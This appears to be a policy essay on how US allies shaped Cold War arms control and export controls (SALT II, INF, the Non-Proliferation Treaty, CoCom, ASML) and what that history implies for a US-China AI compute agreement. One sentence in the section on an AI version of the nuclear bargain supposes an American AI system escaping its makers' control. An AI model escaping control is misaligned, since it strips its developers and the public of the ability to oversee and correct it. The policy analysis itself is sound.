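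Europeans had won on the aircraft, but SALT II gave them new worries. A protocol to the June 1979 treaty barred both sides, until the end of 1981, from deploying ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres. European governments saw these missiles as a possible answer to new Soviet missiles and feared that the temporary ban would become permanent. They also worried that a clause against circumventing the treaty would stop the United States from sharing missile technology with them. Washington had to assure NATO that existing cooperation would continue.

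West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had described the underlying fear in a London speech in October 1977. He argued that if the superpowers' long-range arsenals cancelled each other out, Soviet superiority in shorter-range weapons and conventional forces would matter more in Europe. An agreement could therefore be fair to both Washington and Moscow and still leave West Germany less secure. The Senate never voted on SALT II, which stalled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Allied objections did not cause the treaty to fail, but they helped determine what it left out, and medium-range missiles in Europe became the next crisis.

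### The INF Treaty: allied unity and a German concession

The Soviet SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads that could strike any West European capital from deep inside the Soviet Union. On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany would take all 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. The 464 cruise missiles would go to Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. The West German government had insisted that another continental state without nuclear weapons also accept missiles, so that West Germany would not face Soviet pressure alone.

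Each half of the decision addressed one of the two fears. American missiles in Europe would make it harder for the United States to stay out of a European war. The offer of talks was meant to reassure the many voters who feared that the missiles would turn their countries into a battlefield, but hundreds of thousands of people still protested.

Formal negotiations on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began in November 1981. Ronald Reagan proposed to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this class. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the number of missiles Britain and France had between them, if NATO deployed none. London and Paris refused to have their forces counted in the negotiations because they regarded them as a last resort for national survival. Washington said it could not bargain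 over weapons it did not own. West Germany also had reason to object, because the offer would have left it facing 162 Soviet missiles with no American ones on the continent to match them.

So the allies' refusal delayed a deal, and their internal politics kept the outcome uncertain. The West German parliament approved the deployment in November 1983, the first missiles arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The Belgian government hesitated until March 1985. The Dutch put off their decision until November 1985, and the INF treaty was signed before any missiles reached the Netherlands. But most of the deployment went ahead, which gave Moscow a reason to make concessions to get the missiles removed. By October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped the demand to count British and French weapons, and in February 1987 he stopped making an INF deal depend on limits to American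 missile defence.

The allies' share of the credit for this is disputed. Gorbachev wanted lower military spending and better relations with the West, and he might have made a deal with a less united NATO. But if Italy and West Germany had refused the missiles in 1983, the United States would have had almost nothing to offer a Soviet leader in return for giving up weapons.

Japan influenced the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles without taking part in the talks. A provisional formula of October 1986 would have removed the missiles from Europe but let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia, within range of Japan. Prime Minister Nakasone Yasuhiro had urged Reagan for years not to accept a deal that protected Europe but left Asia exposed. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to scrap the Asian missiles too. Japanese lobbying was probably not the only reason, because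 a worldwide ban was also easier to verify.

The last obstacle came from West Germany. Gorbachev had also offered to eliminate missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, which alarmed part of Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition. The land-based missiles left in Europe would then be short-range ones, most of which would hit East or West Germany if fired. Bonn accepted in June 1987 but wanted to keep its 72 Pershing 1A missiles. The West German air force owned these missiles but the United States held their warheads, so Moscow considered them American, while Washington maintained that they were German.

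On 26 August, Kohl promised to dismantle the Pershing 1As once the superpowers had destroyed their own missiles under a ratified treaty. Three weeks later, the American and Soviet foreign ministers announced an agreement in principle. Because West Germany made this promise separately, Washington could say that it had not traded away an ally's weapons, and Moscow could still count on their removal.

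Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and Soviet inspectors gained access to American missile bases in allied countries. The treaty did not cover British or French forces.

### Would chips on allied soil count?

If the United States and China ever agreed on national limits for compute, they would have to decide whose assets count, as the SALT negotiators did. A data centre may be located in one country, owned from another and used from a third.

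| Counting rule | American company's data centre in Japan | Japanese company's data centre in Japan | Data centre in Malaysia rented by a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | Japan | Japan | Malaysia |
| By owner | United States | Japan | The owner's country |
| By user | Whoever rents it | Japan, if it trains its own models | China |

Suppose an agreement limits the United States and China to 10 million processors each, and American companies own 9 million at home and 3 million in allied countries. Counted by location, the United States is 1 million under its limit, and its companies could keep building in Japan even after reaching the limit at home. Beijing would have the same complaint Moscow had about American aircraft in Europe. Counted by owner, the United States is 2 million over. Cuts abroad would be politically easiest, so Japan or Britain might lose computing power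 to save data centres in Texas. Counting by user would match the danger best, because the danger depends on who trains the model, but inspectors can see a building much more easily than they can identify its customers.

China could also insist that the million processors owned by allied companies count against the United States. That would repeat the quarrel over British and French missiles, and Tokyo would be right to ask what authority Washington had to use up a Japanese allowance. Japan's Noetra cluster, though, has more in common with the Pershing 1A, because its owner is Japanese and it depends on American processors. Kohl's solution might therefore work again, with Japan separately promising to limit Noetra for as long as the United States and China kept to their own limits. That would be a larger concession than the 72 ageing missiles Kohl gave up at Moscow's demand, because Noetra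 is meant to support Japanese industry for years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues largely avoids the counting problem because it caps each training run rather than a country's total, so an ally would not lose computing power to an American quota.

American and Chinese officials have not reached this stage. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says their dialogue still has to settle who takes part, how it relates to chip export controls and how to include other countries. An ally that wants a say in how to count would do well to raise it now, before the two sides commit to a number.

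### Would allies keep access to models?

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed allied governments that their access to American AI depended on a decision in Washington. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order, a Commerce Department letter that required a licence for any foreign access. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass.

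Alliance membership did not help. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). NATO was among the institutions that lost access without notice. The Commerce Department authorised release to selected trusted partners before it lifted the controls.

Europe's reaction was quick and unusually broad. The European Commission said such controls should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Politicians as far apart as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders called for Europe to build its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* objects that the order sorted people by nationality, leaving an American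 cybercriminal untouched while cutting off French and British users who posed no threat. It rejects, however, the popular idea that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe.

The order was not part of a bargain with China, so it is weak evidence about how an AI safety agreement would affect allies. It does show that a security worry can outweigh an alliance within a day. A US-China agreement to keep dangerous models from spreading would give Washington a standing reason for similar cut-offs, and China would be entitled to complain about exceptions for America's allies. Allies would therefore want any exemption written into the agreement. Britain appealed to the White House for one only after the order was issued, which is a poor precedent.

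### Documented fears and likely ones

Allied unease about American talks with China is well documented for 2026, though mostly in general terms. Denny Roy's *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips* (2026) describes both countries as apprehensive about the September summit but hoping for more American support. After Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin together in November, a Japanese official said Tokyo was relieved that "nothing major was decided", according to *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026). Another Japanese official said Trump's wooing of Xi had reinforced doubts about the American commitment, according to *As Trump courts Xi and Putin*, a Reuters report published in Japan Today. None of these officials was talking about AI. They feared what the leaders might agree about Asia's security. The only AI deals so far are the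 warning channel and the pledge of human involvement in military decisions, and neither obviously harms Japan's interests.

Taiwan's worry has a firmer basis. Trump called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Its analysts nevertheless expected no major change in American policy. Nothing on record ties the arms package to AI. But if Washington badly wanted a limit on AI training, withholding arms from Taiwan would be one of the few concessions it could offer that Beijing values highly and that would cost American industry relatively little.

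The other allies' fears about an AI deal made without them can only be inferred. Japan would probably object most to a trade of advanced chips for Chinese restraint, because those chips could also serve the Chinese armed forces. South Korea would share that worry and also have a commercial one, because it ranks third in notable AI models, far behind the two leaders, and a freeze might keep it there. European governments have already lost access to American models once, so they may care more about guaranteed access than about advanced chips going to China. These governments could also split, as France and West Germany did in the 1980s when their interests in a missile deal differed.

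Some allies may fear having no deal more than they fear a deal. Many of the Europeans who marched against the Pershing IIs wanted Washington to negotiate harder, and a Japanese or Dutch voter who worries about uncontrollable AI could welcome a US-China limit even at some cost to national industry. Allied governments can also accept a limit more easily if they helped shape it. During the INF talks, American negotiators met regularly with a NATO consultative group to discuss proposals that could still be changed. According to Japan Today's *Trump briefs Takaichi on trilateral summit with Xi, Putin*, Trump briefed Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae "in detail" in a 20-minute telephone call in November 2026, after the summit had ended.

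## Protection in exchange for restraint: the nuclear bargain and its use for AI

An ally that fears abandonment can arm itself, and after 1945 the most powerful weapons available were nuclear. The United States instead offered its allies extended deterrence, a promise to deter attacks on them with its own forces, including nuclear ones. In return, the allies were to forgo nuclear weapons of their own. A similar trade might one day persuade allies not to build frontier AI, if the conditions that made the nuclear bargain work also hold for AI.

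The nuclear promise was hard to believe. An American president who used nuclear weapons to defend Hamburg would invite a Soviet attack on New York. Europeans worried about this more after 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed that Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Long-range weapons alone would have left Washington to choose between "surrender or suicide", as van Hooft writes in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). The United States therefore also stationed large forces in allied countries, where an invader would have to fight them. The French general Ferdinand Foch had used the same reasoning before the First World War. Asked how many British soldiers France needed, he said that one private would do and that the French would make sure he was killed, as Lanoszka recounts in *Atomic Assurance* (2018).

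Promises of protection often did not end allies' interest in nuclear weapons. About thirty states have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and Lanoszka notes that more than half of them sided with the United States. This doesn't prove that protection failed, because America's partners included many of the rich industrial countries that were best able to pursue them.

### The shared force and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

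In December 1957, NATO decided to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe. Americans held the warheads, and only the president could release them for use by allied aircraft and missiles. West Germany would therefore have no say in how a nuclear war started, even though it would be a battlefield in one. American leaders also feared that the number of nuclear states would grow quickly. In March 1963, John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear states (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*).

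The United States responded by proposing the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. American officials hoped that West Germans would feel less need for a national nuclear force if they shared in a common one. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. France disliked the plan because it would strengthen American leadership of NATO, and Britain was uneasy about what it meant for its own nuclear force and about West German access to nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that the members would eventually replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

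Moscow let Washington know in late 1963 that it would sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if the Americans dropped the force. In December 1964, Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept it. He leaked his own instructions to a newspaper so that both the Soviets and the plan's supporters in the State Department would notice. The next year his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a committee in which allies would discuss nuclear plans and targets. This became NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Officials called the ships a "hardware" solution and the committee a "software" one. Through the committee, Bonn received information and could give its views, but it had no power to decide.

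The treaty's drafts show how much depended on what counted as spreading nuclear weapons.

| Text | What nuclear states could not give | Consequence for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Weapons in the "national control" of a non-nuclear state | A shared force remained possible |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Any right to take part in owning, controlling or using the weapons | Existing arrangements might have become illegal |
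| Final treaty, 1968 | Weapons, or control over them, to any recipient | No shared force, but Americans could keep warheads in Europe and consult allies |

Johnson had offered a definition that made the final wording possible. In a January 1966 letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, he wrote that proliferation occurs when a country without nuclear weapons acquires its own, or gains the right or ability to fire them without an existing nuclear power's agreement. An ally could therefore host American warheads, train to deliver them and help plan their use without this counting as proliferation. In September 1966 the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer". American and Soviet negotiators spent a week in New York that month working out the language.

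Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text from UNODA, the UN disarmament office) forbids nuclear states to transfer the weapons or control over them "directly, or indirectly", or to help, encourage or induce other states to get them. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to receive them, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article mentions consultation or the stationing of warheads in allied countries.

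Russia has argued since 2014 that NATO's arrangements violate both articles. Alberque, who worked for NATO when he wrote, replies that the two superpowers drafted the text to let the arrangements continue. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), from a Russian research organisation, is less definite. It reports that the dispute held up the talks for almost three years until the parties set it aside. Both accounts are consistent with a bargain in which Moscow tolerated a practice it disliked because it gained assurance that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

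West Germany still had to sign, and opponents in its conservative parties compared the treaty to Versailles. The superpowers made concessions, including limiting the treaty to 25 years instead of having it run indefinitely. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy body, would check compliance, which eased fears that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Washington also accepted that a future European federation could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

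These concessions were not enough while the conservatives held the chancellorship. The Social Democrat Willy Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969, and he needed to sign the treaty to pursue better relations with Eastern Europe. According to Payne's *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (2026), Brandt's government signed on 28 November and set out conditions, including the continuation of NATO's collective security and the American guarantee. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

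### Did the United States have to threaten West Germany?

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that reassurance alone could not have stopped allies from seeking nuclear weapons. A state in a dangerous place can never be certain that its patron will keep a promise for decades, so it will want a bomb as insurance. The patron must therefore threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally goes ahead, and promise to keep protecting it if it stops. The more the ally depends on the patron for its defence, the better the threat works. *Article Review 50* (Miller, 2016), which reviews Gerzhoy's article, cites its finding that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of the 12 were hosting American troops and warheads at the time.

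Much of the case that a US threat was decisive rests on a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the conservative parliamentary leader Rainer Barzel that if West Germany refused the treaty and defended itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and go through a period in which it "might well be destroyed". Lanoszka doubts that this changed much. West Germany had already decided against an independent bomb, and Barzel apparently left the threat out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, and Brandt signed it when the Nixon administration was applying little pressure.

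Lanoszka pays more attention to how allied nuclear programmes start. In July 1956 a newspaper reported that the Americans might cut their army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer protested, and West Germany later joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. Lanoszka argues that large or sudden troop cuts push an ally from ordinary worry into seeking its own weapons. By then the patron has to regain the ally's trust, and threatening to leave may only confirm the ally's suspicions. He concludes that preventing a programme is easier than stopping one.

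Lanoszka also asks how threats of abandonment can end an interest in nuclear weapons that the fear of abandonment created. Under Gerzhoy's theory, an ally has a reason to arm if its protector will leave regardless, but a reason not to arm if the protector will leave only in response to its arming. Lanoszka replies that even a conditional threat deepens the ally's doubts. Both effects could well operate at once.

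In his view, a patron's best source of leverage over an ally is the ally's economic and technological dependence. He recognises that West Germany is a poor example, because it had become rich and Washington needed it as a front-line state. Bonn had promised to buy American arms to offset the cost of American troops, but in the first year of a 1964 agreement it paid only $267 million out of $1.14 billion. Since Washington could not collect this money, it was unlikely to force a nuclear decision on Bonn by economic means.

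Some of Lanoszka's evidence supports Gerzhoy's argument, however. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr warned in 1968 against straining relations with "our protector", and Kiesinger privately admitted that West Germany would have to sign in the end. Lanoszka calls this pressure diffuse, but it came from military dependence, which Gerzhoy says makes coercion possible. Rostow's warning probably did not decide the matter, but West Germany's need for American protection clearly narrowed its choices.

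Miller finds Gerzhoy's account of coercion convincing but raises two problems. First, the theory does not specify how much reassurance must go with the threat. West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons revived when Johnson dropped the shared force, so troops and consultation may not have been enough. Second, the theory does not explain why an ally would begin a programme if it could foresee the patron's reaction. Miller suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing its policy until the 1970s, so the West Germans might not have expected such harsh pressure.

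### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea fits Lanoszka's account of how nuclear programmes start very closely. In 1970 Richard Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions there, which would cut the force from 61,000 to 40,000 by mid-1971. President Park Chung-hee had sent troops to Vietnam partly because he believed this would keep the Americans in Korea. By August he had set up two bodies that later oversaw a secret nuclear programme. The number of American tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed, so the loss of soldiers seems to have mattered more to Park than the warheads that remained.

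The US embassy in Seoul reported South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in late 1974, while it was still at an early stage. Gerald Ford's administration threatened to cut off loans for Kori 2, a planned nuclear power station. It also persuaded France to stop helping with a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and it promised President Park Chung-hee that American troops would stay. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. These measures had force because South Korea depended on imports for more than half of its energy, up from less than a tenth, and nuclear power was its main hope of reducing them.

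Scholars disagree about whether Washington also threatened to end the alliance. Some accounts, based on later interviews, say it did. Lanoszka found no document of such a threat, but he cites a British record in which the American ambassador in Seoul said he had orders to tell Park that the United States would cut off economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from the country if South Korea went ahead. Removing the weapons would have been a military penalty, though a lesser one than ending the alliance. Lanoszka's evidence therefore supports his point about dependence without ruling out a weaker version of Gerzhoy's.

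Jimmy Carter soon put this settlement at risk. In May 1977 he ordered the withdrawal of all American ground troops from South Korea by 1982. He also wanted Park warned that making nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, although the withdrawal already seemed to be ending much of it. Carter dropped the plan after opposition from Congress, the armed forces and allies. South Korean scientists went on experimenting with plutonium and uranium into the early 1980s, in breach of their country's safeguards agreement.

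Taiwan held out longer even though it depended heavily on the United States. It started a nuclear weapons programme after China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. During the 1970s Washington blocked foreign sales, demanded control over nuclear material and repeatedly got Taiwan to promise to stop. American officials then discovered a secret uranium-enrichment project. In the 1980s they learned of another secret facility from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who was working for American intelligence and defected. The United States then forced Taiwan to close its main reactor by threatening to stop deliveries of the heavy water it needed to run. President Chiang Ching-kuo said that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

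Miller credits the threat of sanctions for much of the restraint that allies showed after these cases. Lanoszka thinks that good intelligence did more than sanctions to stop Taiwan, and he notes that the United States pressed both governments quietly, so other countries may not have learned the lesson. Korda (2018) examined West Germany and South Korea in *The only choice is both choices* and recommended combining assurance with coercion. He found that relying on either alone encourages an ally to hedge by developing nuclear capabilities in secret while still under the patron's protection. South Korea's experience under Ford and then Carter supports this. Ford offered Park continued protection along with penalties for proliferation, whereas Carter removed Park's reason to comply before securing his compliance.

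### How far the bargain has weakened by 2026

Several allies now doubt that the United States will keep its side of the bargain. In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, the United States promised continued nuclear protection for Europe but expected Europeans to provide most of the conventional defence. The Trump administration also threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. According to van Hooft, European and Asian allies have responded by reconsidering whether to remain without nuclear weapons, looking to France and Britain for protection, and buying long-range conventional missiles. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger French arsenal and nuclear exercises with several European partners. Van Hooft expects more countries to make technical preparations for nuclear weapons, but few to rush to build them.

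Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in February that Germany had begun talks with France on a European nuclear deterrent within NATO. A serving German general has called for German tactical nuclear weapons. One poll showed Germans evenly divided on whether their country needs nuclear weapons, although other polls found a majority against. Payne doubts that Germany will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under present conditions. He observes that German commentators mostly worry about Washington's political commitment, while American experts worry more about the balance of weapons with Russia. A larger American arsenal would therefore do little to reassure Berlin.

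Americans have also become less certain about their half of the bargain. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about whether the United States should accept allies acquiring nuclear weapons or help them do so.

| Question | Answers from 42 experts |
|---|---|
| Outlook on allied nuclear weapons in the expert's circles | 21 negative, 15 mixed or becoming more positive, 4 clearly positive, 2 not discussed |
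| Will acceptance become official US policy? | 30 thought it unlikely, 7 expected silent tolerance, 5 said yes or yes under certain conditions |
| Are allies hedging against abandonment? | 8 said they already are, 31 said they soon will |

These are the views of a small expert group, not of the government. Before joining the Pentagon, Elbridge Colby argued that non-proliferation should sometimes give way to containing China, but in office he said that Washington would "strenuously oppose" the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly in Europe. However, 23 of the experts also thought that the United States was abandoning its old refusal to let allies enrich uranium or extract plutonium, citing the administration's dealings with South Korea and Saudi Arabia. An ally with these facilities can come close to a bomb without leaving the treaty, and Washington loses much of the technological leverage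 that worked on Seoul in the 1970s.

### An AI version of the bargain

In an AI version, allies would agree not to train models above a set limit, and the United States would use its own frontier systems to help protect them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes a similar offer to states that join. The argument that allies could safely accept depends on five premises:

1. Allies want frontier AI mainly for security.
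2. The patron can give them its protective effect without handing over the technology.
3. The allies believe the promise.
4. Outsiders can see whether the allies are holding back.
5. The patron can supply the economic value of AI separately.

Allies want frontier AI for both security and industry. Governments expect to use it for cyber defence, intelligence and weapons, and they fear a rival with better systems, but projects such as Noetra and the European gigafactories are also meant to help industry. West German industry lost no sales when the country renounced nuclear warheads, and Bonn argued hardest over the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect on its civilian reactor business. With AI, civilian business is most of what an ally would give up.

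If the limit were set well above what industry needs, allies would have to give up only the most capable models. They could keep the smaller ones, which are enough for many factory robots and office tools. The much lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict models that industry needs. Some Europeans also want their own AI so that no foreign government can switch it off, and American protection cannot satisfy that wish.

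**A patron can protect its allies with AI without giving them the technology.** Nuclear weapons protect an ally without being fired, but much of AI's protection comes from using it, for instance to find flaws in an ally's software before an attacker does. An American threat to retaliate might deter a disastrous cyberattack, but it would do less against many small intrusions whose origin is uncertain. The United States would therefore have to let its allies' defenders use its models. They could do so without holding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, much as NATO allies train to deliver warheads that Americans guard.

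An AI agreement with China could follow Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by banning the transfer of model weights, and of control over them, while allowing supervised use by allies. Beijing might tolerate this, as Moscow tolerated NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, because it would know that no additional state controlled a frontier model. But a model can help an allied army or intelligence agency every day, while a warhead under American guard gives its host no new ability in peacetime, so China would have more reason than the Soviet Union had to treat such access as proliferation.

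A U.S. promise to retaliate could not protect Japan from an American AI system that escaped its makers' control. Allies could ask for a place on a committee, similar to the Nuclear Planning Group, that reviews tests of American models. That would give them warning and some influence, though the Nuclear Planning Group never gave NATO allies a veto.

**Allies believe the promise.** An AI guarantee is in some ways easier to trust than a nuclear one, because keeping a model available does not put American cities at risk and the ally can see every day that the service still works. But the United States can also cut off access quickly and easily. Nixon's troop withdrawal took about a year and left Park time to protest, while Washington cut off foreign users of two frontier models without notice in June 2026. The British defence minister Denis Healey used to say that a five per cent chance of American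 retaliation was enough to deter Moscow, while the European allies needed ninety-five per cent before they felt safe. If allied doubts about AI are like the German doubts Payne describes, better American models would not remove them.

An American veto over AI could stop hospitals, banks and armies from doing their daily work, whereas the veto over nuclear weapons prevented an act that allies hardly ever wanted to carry out. Washington could make access harder to withdraw by putting the servers on the ally's territory and agreeing that neither government could shut them down alone. However, an ally that could keep running a model against American wishes would have something close to what Johnson defined as proliferation, the ability to use the technology without the existing power's consent. More secure access for allies would make it harder to assure China that the technology had not spread.

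A compromise might let Washington refuse to share new models but require several months' notice before it withdrew one that allies already use. Allies would then have time to find substitutes, and the United States could still withhold its most dangerous systems. An emergency exception would be hard to avoid, and allies would rightly ask who decides what counts as an emergency.

Outsiders can only partly see whether allies are holding back. This was true of nuclear restraint. South Korea and Taiwan both broke their promises by doing nuclear work in small laboratories, and the scale of one Taiwanese project became clear only when a defector revealed it. With AI, the United States should be able to tell which allies have enough chips for a large training run, but it would have more trouble telling whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. An ally could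 also keep a promise not to train large models and still adapt a powerful open-weight model from China.

An AI bargain might hold even if the United States could not be certain that its allies would keep to it. Japan and West Germany gave up nuclear weapons but kept the ability to enrich uranium, and the United States accepted that they could have built a bomb. It would have to accept a similar risk with AI, because allies will not close every large data centre. A country with enough chips and engineers could begin a prohibited training run as soon as it decided to leave the agreement. The United States would therefore need to keep its leverage over the supply of chips for as long as it wanted the restraint to last.

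A nuclear patron can supply the technology's economic value separately from its military value. In the 1970s, for example, the United States could sell South Korea power reactors while denying it a plant for extracting plutonium. AI's economic and military uses can't be separated as cleanly. A model that checks a bank's software for errors can also search a foreign power grid for weaknesses. Washington could use safeguards to hold back some dangerous abilities, but the general skill at coding and reasoning that makes a model valuable to companies also makes it useful to armies.

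The strongest reply is that the United States need not separate the two, because allies with assured access to models might not need to build their own. If Japanese companies could use the best American models on the same day and at the same price as American companies, Japan would get much of the productivity gain. Most allies have little chance of matching the leading models anyway, and they could spend the money they saved on using AI in their hospitals and factories.

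But a customer does not get a producer's profits, experience or bargaining power. American companies would set the prices, and allied users might have to send them sensitive data. An ally whose developers had closed would struggle to start again if the terms worsened. Assured access therefore suits a country such as Estonia, which will mostly use foreign AI in any case, better than South Korea or Japan, which want to sell their own. These larger allies would probably also want a share of the revenue or a guaranteed supply of processors.

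Allies would also compare the offer with what they had already built. South Korea's bomb was still a research project when Ford offered his mixture of promises and threats, and some of the work continued anyway. Japan and the European Union are already planning large AI projects, so the number of companies, workers and politicians who would lose from stopping grows each month. Lanoszka's finding that preventing a nuclear program is easier than reversing one suggests that Washington should offer access before these projects are running. It would also have to avoid cutting allies off for unrelated reasons before then. Carter threatened the security relationship with South Korea when he was already withdrawing troops, and an American president who had already restricted an ally's access to AI would likewise have little left to withhold.

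## Export controls and supply-chain leverage among allies

The United States could hold its allies to an AI bargain only while they needed something it could withhold. Some allies also control things the United States needs, as the Netherlands does through ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* previews a study of whether such positions bring influence, and gives three tests for a chokepoint: buyers have few substitutes, newcomers find the business hard to enter, and engineers can't easily invent around it. ASML meets all three. The light source in its extreme ultraviolet machines has more than 450,000 parts, and only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Canon has worked for years on a rival method that stamps patterns onto silicon, but the stamps degrade.

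A government that passes these tests may still lack bargaining power. The Netherlands would lose jobs and tax revenue if it stopped ASML's sales, and a customer could retaliate. Western governments argued over who should bear such losses long before AI chips existed.

### CoCom and the Soviet gas pipeline

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 without a founding treaty. Its members eventually included every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on three lists of goods that none of them would freely sell to the Soviet bloc, covering weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses. Changing a list required every member's agreement. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block. Each government issued its own licences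 and policed its own exporters.

Any member could use the veto, so Washington could stop a French sale but could not add an item that France wanted to keep selling. During the Korean War the members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the others followed. The United States kept its own total embargo. By the late 1970s, however, it was asking for more exceptions to the controls than any other member.

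The worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia. West European companies had contracted to supply pipe, compressors and turbines, and their governments backed the loans and agreed to buy the gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The turbine rotors were a chokepoint because only General Electric, which had designed them, and Alsthom-Atlantique, a French firm with a General Electric licence, could make them. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licences, even if they had already signed their contracts.

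Britain, France, West Germany and Italy defied Reagan's ban on supplying equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a recent law to forbid British companies to comply with the ban. The United States barred companies that shipped equipment from receiving American oil and gas technology. The allies replied that Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, so he was asking Europeans to give up their trade while American farmers kept theirs. In November 1982 he dropped the pipeline ban in return for joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied on the same day that it was a party to any agreement. Gas was flowing to Western Europe by 1984.

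CoCom also depended on members to catch violations by their own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control systems. The export papers described a simpler machine. A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom about it in 1985, but the committee had no inspectors, and the Japanese ministry in charge accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

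The case became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and a 1988 trade law shut Toshiba and Kongsberg out of US government contracts for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports. The military damage is uncertain because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. An AI rule that relied on each chip-exporting government to check its own companies' paperwork would have the same weakness that allowed these sales.

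CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. So when the Biden administration decided in 2022 to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China, it had no committee that could block sales. It could use American law and put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers.

### The negotiation over ASML's machines

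ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines print chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below, and the Netherlands had kept these machines out of China since 2019. The new dispute was about immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, with a longer wavelength. They can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. ASML dominates this market too, though Japan's Nikon competes in it.

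| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Unpublished deal to limit sales of Dutch immersion machines to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the most precise immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Licences for less precise Dutch machines bound for advanced chip production |
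| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for those same machines, replacing American jurisdiction |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rules on chipmaking equipment, including ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

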